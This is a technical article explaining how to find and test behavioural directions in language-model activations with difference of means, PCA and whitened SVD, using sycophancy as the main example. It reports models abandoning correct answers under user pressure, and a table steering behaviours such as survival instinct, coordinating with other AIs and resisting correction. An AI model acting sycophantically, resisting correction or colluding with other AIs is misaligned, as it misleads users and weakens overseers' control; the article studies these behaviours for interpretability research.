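# Finding behavioural directions in language models with principal components, whitened SVD and sparse autoencoders

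## What is a behavioural direction, and what would show that one had been found?

As a large language model generates text, it holds its working state as long lists of numbers. Some behaviours, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong or playing a role, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. The further the state lies along such a behavioural direction, the more likely the behaviour is. An operator could detect the behaviour by measuring the state along the direction, or change the behaviour by pushing the state one way or the other. Researchers look for these directions in recorded states with methods such as principal component analysis, singular value decomposition after whitening, and sparse autoencoders. Almost any set of recordings will yield a direction. It is harder to show that the direction is related to the behaviour, partly because "related" can mean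 several different things.

### Activations as vectors

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set it out, each layer updates a token's vector by addition:

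h(new) = h(old) + a + f

The term a comes from the attention sublayer, a set of parallel "heads" that move information between tokens. The term f comes from the feed-forward sublayer, often called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer reads from a token's running vector and only adds to it, so researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

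An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Of the two models in Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, one has 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers, and the other has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

Most of what follows needs only three operations on such vectors. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v of length 1, v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, measures how far h extends along v. The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The covariance matrix Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ], where μ is the average activation, measures how each pair of coordinates varies together across a dataset. The variance of the data along any direction v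 of length 1 is vᵀΣv.

### Why a behaviour might have a direction at all

According to the linear representation hypothesis, as stated in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the projection onto that direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong form of the hypothesis, this holds for every concept, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where a feature is something the model itself represents. The evidence favours the weak form, in which this holds for some concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several counterexamples, including features that need more than one dimension (Engels and colleagues, 2025). For instance, a position on a circle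 takes two coordinates, so a single direction captures only part of it.

A direction can still be useful in such cases. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a simple projection is often enough to read a concept with curved geometry, even when changing the concept takes something more complicated than adding a vector.

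The superposition hypothesis concerns numbers. It holds that models represent many more features than their activations have dimensions. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model could use those. The cost is interference. If h is a sum of features, then projecting it onto one of them gives

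vᵢ·h = αᵢ + (the sum over every other feature j of αⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ)

and the extra terms vanish only when the directions are exactly perpendicular. The main evidence is that single coordinates of an activation often respond to several unrelated concepts, though Barez and colleagues note a result by Lecomte and colleagues that this can happen even when there are enough coordinates to go round. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. If it is right, nobody should expect to find a behaviour in a single coordinate, and every projection will carry some contamination from unrelated features.

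### Contrast data and the difference of means

Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of giving up a correct answer under social pressure, is a convenient example because researchers can score it against the facts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answers that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. When the user says that this doesn't sound right and asks whether the model is sure, it apologises and reverses its answer.

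To look for a direction, researchers assemble contrast data: two sets of prompts or responses that differ in the behaviour and, ideally, in nothing else. The simplest thing to do with them is to subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h when the model gives in) − mean(h when it holds firm)

This difference of means is the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat. Fel and colleagues built one version from 4,706 conversations in which a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, received one of 17 scripted challenges, and answered again. The model abandoned its correct answer in 2,217 conversations and kept it in 2,489. They averaged the layer-17 activations over the final reply in each group, then subtracted one average from the other.

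The weak point is the phrase "in nothing else". Suppose an activation contains an amount b of the behaviour along v and an amount n of some nuisance, say apologetic wording, along u. Averaging removes random noise, but it leaves

d = (b₊ − b₋) v + (n₊ − n₋) u

where the plus and minus signs mark the two groups. The nuisance drops out only if both groups contain equal amounts of it. Topic is an obvious danger, since a model gives in more readily on some questions than on others. Aamir and Bin Adil dealt with this by subtracting within each question, using only questions on which the model had sometimes flipped and sometimes held, and then averaging the differences. Wording is more awkward. Fel and colleagues found that a direction built from replies with a short phrase of agreement or disagreement steered sycophancy better than one built from bare answer letters, so it isn't obvious that the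 apology is a nuisance at all. It may be part of the behaviour, and whoever builds the dataset has to decide.

One can also check whether the individual differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between the single-example differences and their mean predicted how reliably the mean would change behaviour. The lengths of the differences predicted this much less well. If the differences point in many unrelated directions, their mean is probably not a behavioural direction.

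### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model is generating text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction, for v of length 1:

h′ = h − v(v·h)

After this, the projection v·h′ is exactly zero and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. But if ordinary activations all have a projection of around 5, setting it to 0 puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and any change in behaviour may come from that. A gentler variant, which Fel and colleagues include among their measures, replaces the projection with that of another, randomly chosen example, so the value stays in its usual range but no longer matches the input.

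### Four claims about one vector

A claim to have found a direction for sycophancy may mean that the direction detects sycophancy, that changing it changes how sycophantic the model is, that changing it affects little else, or that the model itself uses it when behaving sycophantically. Each of these claims needs its own measurement.

How well a direction detects a behaviour has to be measured on examples that weren't used to find it. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil with 52 conversations from 13 questions, a difference of means scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it, but only 0.53 when whole questions were held out. With about 30 dimensions per example, a difference of means will separate its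 own training points under nearly any labelling, even a meaningless one. At full sample size, the held-out scores were 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other. The thresholds for a real signal, estimated by shuffling the labels, were 0.57 and 0.58, and Aamir and Bin Adil had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum usable score. The same procedure perfectly detected whether a prompt contained a challenge, so it can detect some differences between prompts, although they concede that prompt length and format may explain much of what that control direction picked up.

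The timing of the reading also matters. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activation just before the second answer began, so they were testing prediction. Genadi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, on dialogues that included the second answer. It reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B. Part of that gap may be due to the larger model, but classification is much easier when the text already includes "my apologies".

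To test control, one steers the model and counts how often it gives in, with a random direction for comparison. Genadi and colleagues steered the residual stream along the near-perfect probe's weights. This had almost no effect in Gemma, which gave up 40.7% of its correct answers when challenged without steering and 41.2% with it. In Llama 3.2 the same steering cut the rate from 51.7% to 44.2%, but random vectors added to the attention and feed-forward outputs cut it about as much, to 42.7% and 44.7% respectively. Steering selected attention heads worked better, lowering the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama.

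In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found a similar gap outside sycophancy. They copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the answer was right. Probes distinguished the two kinds on unseen questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. But turning the model's state towards the average direction for a task left accuracy unchanged at 46%. Using a separate direction for each question raised it to 85%. Those directions were built from activations already known to produce the right answer, so they may simply contain the answer, but that would not change the result for the average direction.

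Testing specificity, the claim that little else changes, requires measuring what should stay the same. For sycophancy, that includes the accuracy of the first answer, before any challenge, and the coherence of the text. When Genadi and colleagues steered four feed-forward layers of Llama at once, first-answer accuracy fell from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. Another check is whether the model still corrects a wrong answer when the user is right. When challenged on Genadi and colleagues' test questions, Gemma changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 21% of cases and from wrong to right in 11%. A direction that only makes a model stubborn would reduce both kinds of change, so counting only the first would make stubbornness look like a reduction in sycophancy.

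The remaining question is whether the model uses the direction, since a model can encode information without relying on it. Fel and colleagues showed this with an image classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds on photographs where the background always matched the bird. After ordinary training, the classifier had only 51.6% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, because it had learned to rely on the background. Penalising its dependence on a background direction raised that accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Under three of the penalties, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly, so the information remained in the activations even though the classifier had mostly stopped using it.

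The corresponding test for sycophancy is to ablate the direction, or swap its value between examples, in ordinary conversations without steering, and see whether the model gives in less often. Successful steering can't replace this test, because a strong enough intervention may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses otherwise. A null result is also hard to interpret, since later layers can compensate for what an ablation removes. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that does control a behaviour need not be the only representation of it, or a complete one.

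### Why the best detector is often the wrong thing to add

A probe with 99.6% accuracy can still be poor at steering a model. One likely reason is the difference between a filter and a pattern, which has been familiar in brain imaging for over a decade. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from measurements, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in those measurements. In language models, the filter amounts to a reading direction and the pattern to a writing direction.

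The simplest example has two channels. The first records a signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the distractor, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). But the signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is (1, 0). Someone who took the filter's weights to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that it is equally strong in both channels.

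In the example, steering along the filter direction by adding α(1, −1) to the measurements gives s + d + α and d − α, which is what we would see if the signal had risen by 2α and the distractor had fallen by α. Steering along the pattern by adding α(1, 0) raises the signal by α and leaves the distractor unchanged. Ablating the filter direction leaves s/2 + d in both channels, so half the signal remains in the first channel and the same amount appears in the second, which never contained it. Ablating the pattern leaves 0 and d, which removes the signal completely.

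In another of their examples the classes differ only in channel one, yet the optimal classifier puts twice as much weight on channel two, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps to cancel it. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 to 0.92 as a result. The general relation for a single signal is

pattern ∝ Σ × filter, or equivalently filter ∝ Σ⁻¹ × pattern

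with Σ the covariance of the data. The two point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, which real activations are not. Fel and colleagues show that the difference of means is the pattern, provided the behaviour varies independently of everything else in the contrast data. That is the same proviso as before, and a nuisance that slips into the contrast data will slip into the writing direction too. Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from averages and not from probe weights for this reason: a classifier's weights also serve to cancel noise, and the weights of their own probes did not point along the difference between the two classes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, where the encoder does the reading and the decoder the writing.

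Genadi and colleagues steered with probe weights, which are a reading direction. Fel and colleagues steered sycophancy with a difference of means and could move the rate anywhere between 90% and 0%, while a random direction lowered it no further than 43%. The distinction between filters and patterns would predict this difference. However, the comparison is loose because Fel and colleagues used larger models and different questions, and picked the layer where steering had the most effect. The choice of direction also can't fully explain the difference, because probe weights did work when Genadi and colleagues applied them to attention heads.

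## When does principal component analysis find the behaviour?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, whereas the difference of means summarises contrast data by an average. PCA needs no labels, so researchers can apply it to activations that nobody has sorted into sycophantic and non-sycophantic. However, the direction it finds is the behaviour's direction only if nothing else varies more than the behaviour, and topic, wording and length often do.

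### The direction of greatest variance

Take n activations with average μ and covariance matrix Σ. The first principal component is the direction v of length 1 that makes the variance vᵀΣv as large as possible. To maximise it while holding the length at 1, we set the gradient of vᵀΣv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. This gives

Σv = λv

so v must be an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that the matrix stretches but doesn't turn. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that the variance along v is λ, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest λ. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives an equivalent recipe: subtract the first component's contribution from every data vector, then find the first component of what is left. The method dates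 from 1901, and Barez and colleagues note that Elman was already applying it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991.

Software usually computes the components by singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises any matrix into ranked pairs of directions. Put the centred activations hᵢ − μ in the rows of a matrix X. Its SVD is X = USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. Then

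Σ = XᵀX/n = V(S²/n)Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, and the variance along the i-th is sᵢ²/n. (SVD also works on a model's weights, or on the matrix of its responses to small changes in an activation, but those analyses look for something else.)

Subtracting the average matters more than it might seem. Without that step, SVD ranks directions by their average squared projection. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, gives the relation between the centred and uncentred matrices, M = E[hhᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ, so along any v

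vᵀMv = vᵀΣv + (v·μ)²

An uncentred analysis scores each direction by its variance plus the square of its average projection. Subtracting the average from raw activations makes sense because it is mostly what all texts have in common. But the average difference between matched activations is the behaviour itself, so subtracting it would remove what the analysis is meant to find.

### How researchers apply PCA to contrast data

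The simplest version pools all the activations, with and without the behaviour, and takes the first component. If the two groups are equal in size and their averages differ by d, then

Σ = (average covariance within the groups) + ddᵀ/4

The behaviour adds only ‖d‖²/4 to the variance along its own direction. Everything that varies within the groups competes with it.

Subtracting paired activations removes some of the variation unrelated to the behaviour. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced a paired procedure called linear artificial tomography. To find a concept such as truthfulness, they insert each stimulus into a template that asks the model how much of the concept the stimulus contains, and record the activation at the last token. To find a function such as honesty, they run the same instruction and response under two prompts, only one of which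 calls for the behaviour, and record an activation at every token of the response. They then subtract the activations in pairs and use the first principal component of the differences as the reading direction. They report that 5 to 128 stimuli are typically enough.

For functions, Zou and colleagues also flip the sign of every other difference before running PCA, because centring would otherwise remove the shift they want to find. If every difference is roughly +d, the average is roughly d, and centring subtracts it. After the flips, half the differences are near +d and half near −d, so their average is near zero and the shift appears as variance along d. For concepts, the order within each pair is arbitrary, so the signs are already mixed.

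Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, avoid the problem in another way, by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. A pair with difference δ becomes +δ/2 and −δ/2, so the overall average is zero and the covariance matrix is a quarter of E[δδᵀ]. Pair-centred PCA therefore gives the same components as uncentred PCA of the differences.

Ordinary centred PCA of the differences does not find the behaviour. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the extreme case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector exactly, while the centred differences are all zero and have no first component. In robotics, *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) uses uncentred PCA to avoid the same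 problem, because centring nearly identical motions would remove the motion and leave the errors. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a toolkit that uses PCA by default, define the direction by an uncentred formula, but some standard routines, including scikit-learn's, subtract the average automatically, so it is easy to centre the differences by mistake.

Centring can leave some trace of the behaviour, because if the shift is large in some pairs and small in others, the variation in its size remains. Some researchers centre on purpose. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, describes a steering vector built from the leading components of centred differences, weighted by the variance each explains. Such a vector captures how the effect of the contrast varies from prompt to prompt, which may or may not resemble its average effect.

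Researchers can also run PCA on the average activation of each class, such as each role the model plays. An analysis of this kind led to the Assistant Axis, which separates a model's default persona from other characters. Averaging m independent examples divides the nuisance variance by m but preserves the differences between classes, so centring does no harm as long as the behaviour differs from class to class.

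None of these versions determines the sign of v, because the data have the same variance along v and −v. Xu and colleagues choose the sign by comparing average projections. If examples with the behaviour have a lower average projection onto v than examples without it, they replace v with −v. The gap between the two averages is v·d, so this rule uses the difference of means to orient the principal component. When v is nearly perpendicular to d, the gap is close to zero and sampling noise determines the sign. PCA also doesn't determine the vector's length, so *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* rescales the combined vector to the length of the difference of means.

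### A worked example

Suppose activations have three coordinates. Axis 1 tracks the length of a reply, axis 2 the behaviour, and axis 3 a formatting detail. The reply with the behaviour is much longer than the one without it in half the pairs and much shorter in the other half, so the difference in length varies widely but averages zero. The coordinates of the differences vary independently, as follows.

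| | Axis 1 (length) | Axis 2 (behaviour) | Axis 3 (formatting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance plus squared average | 9 | 5 | 0.10 |

Centred PCA ranks the axes by the middle row and returns axis 1. Uncentred PCA raises the behaviour's score from 1 to 5, but axis 1 still ranks first with 9. (The averages on axes 2 and 3 create a cross term of 0.6, which tilts the second component slightly and raises its score to 5.07.) The difference of means is (0, 2, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 2/√4.09 = 0.99 with axis 2.

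The second component of the uncentred analysis is the behaviour, but nothing in the output identifies it as such. Someone who takes the first component as the behavioural direction will steer the length of replies instead. The sign rule won't reveal the error, because the average projection on axis 1 is zero and the rule therefore picks a sign at random.

The difference of means is vulnerable to sampling error. With N pairs, the average on axis 1 is typically off by about 3/√N. With 9 pairs the error is 1, which lowers the estimate's cosine with axis 2 to about 0.89. With 100 pairs the cosine is about 0.98. More data therefore improves the difference of means, but it makes PCA converge on axis 1.

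### Why the difference of means usually steers better

Im and Li prove a simple result about this. Suppose a steering vector v should move each activation without the behaviour, h₋, as close as possible to its partner with the behaviour, h₊. The average squared error is

L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The gradient of L is 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], which is zero only when v is the difference of means, d. Since L is convex, this is the minimum. If v must lie along some other unit direction u, the best choice of length reduces the error by (u·d)², which is a fraction cos²(u, d) of the reduction d achieves. For example, a component with cosine 0.3 to d achieves 9% of that reduction.

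This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error, which is not direct evidence about behaviour. Squared error weights every direction equally, but a model's later layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. Im and Li's experiments are therefore the more important evidence. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and seven sets of multiple-choice questions, each testing one behaviour. For each question, they recorded the activation at layer 13 with the matching answer appended and again with the opposite answer, then built steering vectors in several ways. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, first when steered towards the behaviour and then when steered away from it.

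| Behaviour | Difference of means | PCA of differences | PCA of raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69 / 14 | 47 / 24 | 47 / 35 |
| Accepting correction | 86 / 24 | 64 / 51 | 64 / 63 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 65 / 32 | 51 / 41 | 51 / 41 |
| Refusal | 88 / 23 | 64 / 63 | 65 / 64 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 65 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 36 / 33 |
| Survival instinct | 62 / 22 | 55 / 34 | 55 / 34 |
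| Wealth seeking | 64 / 28 | 54 / 44 | 54 / 44 |

The difference of means gave the widest range of control for every behaviour. The PCA vectors had almost no effect on refusal. When Im and Li plotted the activations for accepting correction, the two groups separated along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector.

The answer letter may be the cause, although Im and Li don't test this. If the matching answer is A in some questions and B in others, each difference is roughly d + ℓ or d − ℓ, where ℓ separates the letters. Averaging over a balanced dataset cancels ℓ. But in PCA, ℓ adds its full squared length to the variance, so it becomes the first component whenever it is longer than d.

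The comparison is flawed because Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 and tried multipliers up to 3, but left the difference of means at its natural length. The PCA vectors may have been weak partly because they were too short. This matters even more in their test on free-form answers, where all multipliers were 1 or −1 and PCA of differences moved GPT-4's ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. However, length can't explain the plot, because a vector perpendicular to the behaviour points the wrong way at any length.

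The difference of means did not help everywhere either. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the answer matching the behaviour, steering towards the behaviour lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 points for one-boxing and 53 for survival instinct. Adding the vector from the average negative example to the average positive one can move an already positive example away from the other positive examples.

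Other results mostly agree. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) computed concept directions in Gemma 2 9B by several methods and compared each with a difference of means. The cosine similarity was 0.86 for the weights of a logistic regression and 0.91 for the gap between two cluster centres, but 0.29 for the first principal component. They ran PCA on activations from 17 prompt templates about the same concept, so the templates' wording probably accounted for much of the variance.

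Xu and colleagues found an exception using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They extracted directions from truthful and false answers and tested them on held-out questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, compared with 56.8% for the difference of means. The difference of means was slightly ahead on open-ended answers from the same model, and on both tests in the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. PCA can evidently find a useful direction, but it is hard to predict from these results when it will. In AxBench, a broader benchmark of steering and detection, PCA did worse than most of the alternatives. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) considers both PCA and the difference of means, and adopts the latter because it is simpler and well supported.

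### When PCA should work

By the formulas above, the behaviour is the first principal component of pooled raw activations if ‖d‖²/4 plus the ordinary variance along d exceeds the variance in every other direction. For example, if length has a variance of 9 within each group and the behaviour has a variance of 1, the group means must be more than about 5.7 units apart. With uncentred paired differences, ‖d‖² plus the variance of the differences along d must exceed their variance in every other direction. The separation term is therefore four times as large, and anything common to both members of a pair cancels. But pairing can add noise when the two members vary independently.

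*Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper, gives the exact condition for the first uncentred principal component to point along the average. The average direction must have more energy (variance plus squared average) than any perpendicular direction, and variation along it must be uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that in practice the first uncentred component and the average are often almost collinear. When that happens with paired differences, PCA finds the behaviour by recovering nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

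Averaging can make the condition hold. In the worked example, averaging the differences in groups of three cuts the variances to 3, 0.33 and 0.003 but doesn't change the means. The uncentred scores become 3 for length and 4.33 for the behaviour, so uncentred PCA now returns roughly axis 2. Centred PCA would still return axis 1, because averaging reduces both variances by the same factor. Centred PCA on class averages doesn't have this problem, because the behaviour differs between the classes.

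PCA is most useful when labels are missing and the stimuli vary mainly in one respect. Zou and colleagues built stimuli like this, and their reading directions worked well as detectors. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer with the highest projection gave the Llama 2 chat models an average accuracy of 57% to 61%, depending on the stimuli, compared with 32% for the standard evaluation. When used to compare pairs of events, the directions were right 93% of the time about which was more probable and 91% of the time about which was riskier. But occasional runs had much lower accuracy, which Zou and colleagues attribute to small random samples whose superficial features dominated the first component.

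### Correlated, close and outlying directions

Even when the behaviour accounts for much of the variance, PCA may not isolate it. Barez and colleagues point out that principal components have to be perpendicular, but the features a model represents may not be. For example, if two features vary equally and independently along directions v₁ and v₂ that are 60° apart, the first component lies halfway between them, along v₁ + v₂, and the second along v₁ − v₂. Each feature has a cosine of 0.87 with the first component and ±0.5 with the second, so neither component matches either feature.

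PCA can also blend perpendicular features if they occur together. Suppose apologising and giving in have perpendicular directions, each with variance 1, and their strengths have correlation ρ. In those coordinates, the covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. For any positive ρ, the first component is an even mixture of the two, with variance 1 + ρ, and the second is their difference, with variance 1 − ρ. A researcher using a difference of means can prevent this by balancing the groups, but PCA without labels has no groups to balance.

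If two components have nearly equal variance, the data barely determine their directions. For example, if the true variances along two perpendicular directions are 5.1 and 5.0, sampling error with 2,500 examples typically produces a spurious covariance of about 0.1 between them, which is enough to rotate the first component by 32°. With 128 examples, the error is about 0.45 and the rotation is 42°, close to the 45° of an even mixture. If the variances were 9 and 5, an error of 0.1 would rotate the component by just over 1°. The plane containing both directions is much more stable than either component, provided the remaining variances are well below 5. *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* illustrates the problem using signals made of six shifted copies of one pulse. Ordinary PCA doesn't isolate the pulse, but a version that requires the components to be shifted copies of each other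 does.

Sometimes a few coordinates dominate the variance for reasons unrelated to any behaviour. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds abnormally large activations in a few fixed coordinates, mainly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These activations persist through the middle layers, where researchers often steer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds coordinates in the last layer that take extreme values on most inputs and push the model towards frequent words. These outliers are useful to the model, but they are unwanted variation for anyone looking for a behaviour such as sycophancy.

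They do more damage in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. In models with such spikes in the middle layers, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance there. In models like Llama 3 8B, where values grow gradually and peak at 30 to 40, it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less concentration, with the largest coordinate holding about 9% of the variance on average and between 1% and 17% in individual models. The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference between the papers, since a sample that includes the first token of each text will contain that token's extreme values.

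One remedy is to leave out those tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* instead caps the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations from their average. Matched pairs also help, because an outlier with the same value in both activations cancels in the difference. None of these steps deals with nuisance variation such as length or topic, which can be spread over many coordinates without being extreme in any of them.

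## What does whitening change?

PCA misses a behaviour when something else varies more. Whitening addresses this by rescaling activations so that a chosen reference dataset varies equally in every direction. A direction then ranks highly only if the contrast data extend further along it than the reference data do. Whitened SVD is SVD of the contrast data after this rescaling. It can stop an irrelevant feature with large variance from ranking first, but the steering vector it gives is often just the difference of means. It is also less reliable in directions where the reference data barely vary.

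Two papers give some reason to look in directions with little variance. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model trained on one dataset and then another. A linear probe could separate earlier material from later, but the two overlapped completely on the first two principal components, and the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the directions of highest variance were almost perpendicular to the directions that tracked personality traits at the last token of the prompt.

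### Why whitening needs a second dataset

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of some activations, with eigenvectors in the columns of V and variances on the diagonal of Λ, so that Σ = VΛVᵀ. The whitening matrix is

Σ^(-1/2) = V Λ^(-1/2) Vᵀ

It rotates an activation onto the eigenvectors, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates back. The whitened activations Σ^(-1/2)(h − μ) have covariance

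Σ^(-1/2) Σ Σ^(-1/2) = I

so they vary by 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.

*Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) shows that A⁻¹ whitens the data for any invertible A with AAᵀ = Σ, and that there are many such whitening matrices because any rotation of a whitened dataset is still white. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) proves that, of these, Σ^(-1/2) moves the data least. The choice doesn't affect the result of whitened SVD, because the extra rotation cancels when the result returns to the original coordinates.

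The equation above also shows that whitening a dataset by its own covariance gives every direction variance 1, which leaves PCA with nothing to rank. Σ therefore has to come from other data, which contain the ordinary variation but not the thing of interest. Audio engineers use the same idea to detect when another person starts talking. *DNN-Based Online Source Counting Based on Spatial Generalized Magnitude Squared Coherence* (2026) builds on a method that whitens the current covariance of the microphone signals by their covariance a few moments earlier. The result stays close to the identity matrix while the same people keep talking, and a new voice appears as one direction with high variance.

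### Whitened SVD step by step

1. Record activations on the reference data and compute their covariance Σ.
2. Add a small constant λ, called a ridge, to every variance: Σ_λ = Σ + λI.
3. Take the contrasts δ₁, …, δ_N, for instance the differences between paired activations with and without the behaviour, and multiply each by Σ_λ^(-1/2).
4. Put the whitened contrasts in the rows of a matrix and compute its SVD without subtracting their average. The first right singular vector, u, is the direction of length 1 along which they have the largest average squared projection.
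5. Convert u back to the original coordinates.

Leaving out the ridge for the moment, write C = E[δδᵀ] for the second moment of the contrasts. Step 4 maximises uᵀΣ^(-1/2)CΣ^(-1/2)u subject to uᵀu = 1. Substituting w = Σ^(-1/2)u turns the objective into wᵀCw and the constraint into wᵀΣw = 1, so the method maximises

wᵀCw / wᵀΣw

The numerator is the average squared projection of the contrasts onto w, and the denominator is the variance of the reference data along w. The solutions satisfy Cw = ρΣw, where ρ is the value of the ratio. *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives an equation of the same form for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method that separates classes by comparing the spread between their averages with the spread within them.

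The name "whitened SVD" also belongs to a method for compressing models, which does something quite different. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, want to replace a weight matrix W by a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs on typical inputs X. They find a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, the second moment of the input activations, compute the SVD of WS, drop some of the components, and multiply by S⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. If the smallest components go, the squared error in the outputs is the sum of the squared singular values dropped. This method factorises weights, involves no contrast data, and multiplies by the square root of the activation second moment where the method above divides by the square root of a covariance. As a result it preserves the directions in which activations are largest, while the behavioural version discounts them. (Whitening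 also serves as a preparatory step for training sparse autoencoders, as in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025).)

### Reading and writing directions

The whitened direction u corresponds to two different vectors in the original coordinates. To measure how far an activation extends along u, we compute uᵀΣ^(-1/2)h, which is the projection of h onto

w = Σ^(-1/2)u

This is the reading direction. To move an activation by one unit along u in whitened coordinates, we have to add the vector that whitening turns into u, which is

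a = Σ^(1/2)u

The writing direction a and the reading direction w satisfy a = Σw, where Σ is the reference covariance. This is the relation between patterns and filters in brain imaging. Because wᵀa = 1, adding αa raises the reading by exactly α. It leaves the readings for all the other components unchanged. If the reference data vary equally in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and a and w point the same way.

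Now suppose there is only one contrast, δ, such as the difference of means. Its whitened version is Σ^(-1/2)δ, and u is that vector scaled to length 1. Up to length, then,

reading direction = Σ^(-1/2)Σ^(-1/2)δ = Σ⁻¹δ
writing direction = Σ^(1/2)Σ^(-1/2)δ = δ

Whitening changes the detector but leaves the steering vector unchanged, so any topic or style that contaminated δ is still in it. The same holds with a ridge, because Σ_λ also cancels. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the related point that, in image models, rescaling the features doesn't affect the difference of means the way it affects a classifier's weights.

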